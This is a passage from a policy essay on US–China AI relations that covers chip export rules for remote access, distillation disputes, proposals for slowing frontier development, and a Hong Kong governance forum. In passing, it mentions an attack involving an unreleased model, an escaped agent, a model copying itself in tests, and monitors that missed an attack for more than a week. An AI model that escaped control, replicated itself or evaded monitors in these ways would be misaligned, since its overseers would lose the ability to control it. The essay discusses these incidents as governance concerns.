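The 2023 rules also covered chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they did not specify whether this included renting. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in a foreign data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to a surge in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, although smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China.

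The rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of computing power. The units measure "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips would reach the limit. That is low for a frontier developer, since a cluster of that size would need more than three years to do what 10,000 such chips do in 90 days.

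Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

The official purpose is still national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that rented chips could train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A government might do any of these deliberately, so the rule deals with conflict and misuse more than with misalignment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for a different reason. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it would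 "help protect America's lead in the AI race". American policy has not been consistent, though. In January the same administration had set conditions under which exporters could sell H200 chips to China itself.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" on 17 November. The same day, the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Yet China's account of Xi's meeting with Trump two days later included a call for coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

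The chip dispute therefore did not stop Xi from raising safety, but it may have delayed the detailed work. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, according to South China Morning Post reporting in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Nobody has shown that the chip rule was why they did not meet.

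### Whether an American lead makes caution easier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeats his advice that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" on chips. The argument for combining them is that a developer with a secure lead can stop to test a model without losing first place. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this.

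The actual lead over Chinese models is rather small for this purpose. Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Stopping all work for that long would use up between a sixth and a half of the lead. The wait he proposes would use up less because other research would continue, but the losses from several waits in succession could still add up.

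A lead also improves safety only if American companies use it to proceed more cautiously. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and chip controls do not reduce that competition. Google, for instance, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In his statement, Moolenaar treats the lead as something to keep, and a government with that aim may not want its companies to lose it by slowing down.

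The opposing argument is that containment removes China's reason to cooperate. If Beijing accepted a limit on AI development while the chip controls were in force, it could be agreeing to stay in second place, so it might refuse even if it feared the same accidents as Washington. American negotiators met this problem in Geneva in 2024, where the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls. Looser controls are also one of the few things Washington could offer in return for Chinese restraint, and a promise never to loosen them would rule out that offer.

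According to *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese leaders do not expect the winner of the AI race to take everything. In his view, they believe their industry would soon catch up, as it did with electric cars and smartphones, even if the United States got there first. If he is right, the American lead should alarm Beijing less than Americans might expect, but Beijing would also have less reason to make large concessions for an agreement that slows both countries.

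Xi's request for coordination suggests that the controls have not ended China's interest in talking about safety. They do more damage to openness about computing power, because a Chinese company that uses smuggled chips, or rents them through an intermediary without a licence, can't declare them to an inspector without exposing its supplier. So the controls encourage companies to hide the chips a verifier would need to count. Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as one of the easier subjects for rivals to share, but their ratings do not cover this problem.

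According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires exporters to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own them. These records could aid verification by helping to account for the world's computing power. But the companies keep them to satisfy the US government, so China is unlikely to accept them as neutral evidence.

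### The dispute over distillation

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Answers that show each step of the reasoning are especially useful. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from building competing models this way.

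OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, but published little evidence. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical clues, but outsiders can't check this without the account records.

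DeepSeek had already denied OpenAI's earlier charge in 2025, when the journal *Nature* was reviewing a paper on its R1 model. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data came from the web and so would have included some text written by other AI systems. The denial came before Anthropic's accusation and concerned OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's.

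It is also unclear how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that their lag would roughly double if they could not follow American work so closely, which suggests that copying in a broad sense matters a good deal. But following American work can also mean reading published papers, which breaks no rules.

The dispute mainly obstructs access to models. Someone who tests a model for deception has to ask it thousands of questions and, ideally, read its reasoning. This can look to the developer like small-scale distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies outside China that are majority-owned by Chinese companies.

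These restrictions affect the two sides unequally. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them, but Chinese testers can examine the leading American models only if the owners let them. Shanghai AI Laboratory included several American models in its 2025 evaluation, and stricter checks on customers would make such an evaluation harder to repeat.

Test scores are safer to share than access to a model. Knowing that a model copied itself in 5 out of 100 attempts does not help anyone train a rival model. A full transcript of those attempts might, although other researchers would need it to understand what went wrong. Developers could exchange test software and scores and show the transcripts only to a tester both sides trust, but they have not agreed on one.

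American companies have a safety argument against distillation as well as a commercial one. A copied model may acquire some of the original's skill at hacking without the original's safeguards. This is a good reason to prevent copying, but it is also a reason to share the safeguards, because China will have capable models whether or not its developers distil American ones.

### The calls for a slower pace

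In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to slow frontier AI development enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Within days, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as scaremongering that would hinder the global governance of AI. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presented the proposal as part of an attempt to contain China. This interpretation was easy to make because Amodei had also called for strict chip controls and measures against distillation.

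Amodei and Altman each published a new essay on 30 November. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposes a law with five elements, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
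- A government agency or approved outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would observe the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
- Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

The rules on training and internal use matter most for misaligned systems, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had not been released. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It would give people time to study a new model before it helps make the next one.

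Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after its training ends, a new frontier model may do safety research but may not help make future models more capable. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.

OpenAI's essay proposes limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises the argument that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from losing ground.

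The company suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words, so lower is better. Laboratories would have to measure it in the same way and on the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. They would also have to keep that text out of their training data. OpenAI plans to publish its own progress on this measure, which will give Chinese rivals a clearer idea of how far behind they are. The race models give conflicting results on whether that is safe.

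Critics question the motives behind these appeals. Francis Fong, a Hong Kong technology commentator, noted in June that Anthropic was calling for restraint while preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $1 trillion (Fong, in *AI race nears dangerous tipping point as Anthropic calls for global pause*). Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the start-up Argil, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents shut out newcomers. Altman predicted a day after his own essay that progress would accelerate again in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). None of this makes the proposals wrong, but it helps explain why people outside these companies are wary.

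Neither government has adopted a slowdown as policy. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if regulation fell behind (The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*).

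### The Hong Kong forum

Prominent Chinese experts answered Amodei and Altman in early December, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He did not want regulators to hold back progress over any single worry, but he was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

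Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, and called for compulsory incident reporting. He also wanted China and the United States to make their incident channel operational by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

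Gao's position is closer to Amodei's than the word "reject" in the headlines suggests. Amodei also opposes a general halt and wants incident reporting, and his waiting period targets one danger, full recursive self-improvement. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals could cover some of the same cases. Gao and Amodei differ mainly over whether developers should slow down before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous.

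Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, raised a difficulty for Gao's approach when he warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, restrictions that apply only to systems known to be dangerous could come too late, which is an argument for some kind of waiting period. However, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Xue may prefer stronger continuous monitoring to slower development. Monitoring would help only if it worked, and OpenAI's monitors failed to detect the July attack for more than a week.

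The speakers were experts and advisers, so they did not commit the Chinese government to anything. Their remarks still suggest that the dispute over pace is a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than to other kinds of cooperation, since two countries can agree on what counts as an accident while disagreeing about how fast to build the next model.

### The case against cooperating at all

Some critics would avoid cooperation altogether, partly because they think talks give a rival time to catch up. If American companies held back during negotiations and Chinese ones did not, each month of talks would narrow the American lead. However, this argument holds only if the talks cause one side to hold back. Washington has tightened its chip controls during the talks, and Anthropic and OpenAI attributed their pauses to safety and security work, not to any request from Beijing. The talks seem to have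 delayed the United States very little so far.

Their stronger argument is that nobody can check the pledges. Fong points out that computing is much harder to monitor than conventional weapons and that the two countries have little trust to make up for it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret programme. An AI agreement without inspections could also give a cautious government false confidence and lead it to slow down while its rival trained a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre.

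This is a good reason not to rely on an unverified promise to slow down, but a much weaker reason to avoid exchanges that require no such promise. A laboratory can run a published safety test without trusting its author, and the victim of an escaped agent can use a list of compromised accounts even if it distrusts the sender.

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, gives a further reason to keep talking, describing dialogue as a form of "self-preservation". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as saying that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. For example, American negotiators might learn whether Chinese laboratories have had accidents like OpenAI's, which testing a published model would not reveal.

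Chu also wanted the United States to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to say less at the next meeting, and American officials would be just as guarded if their counterparts had the same aim. The nuclear laboratories continued their exchange for several years although the Chinese hosts knew that some of their visitors worked on intelligence. But if both governments treat AI talks mainly as a source of intelligence, they will probably keep out the engineers who know most about their models and could best explain an accident.
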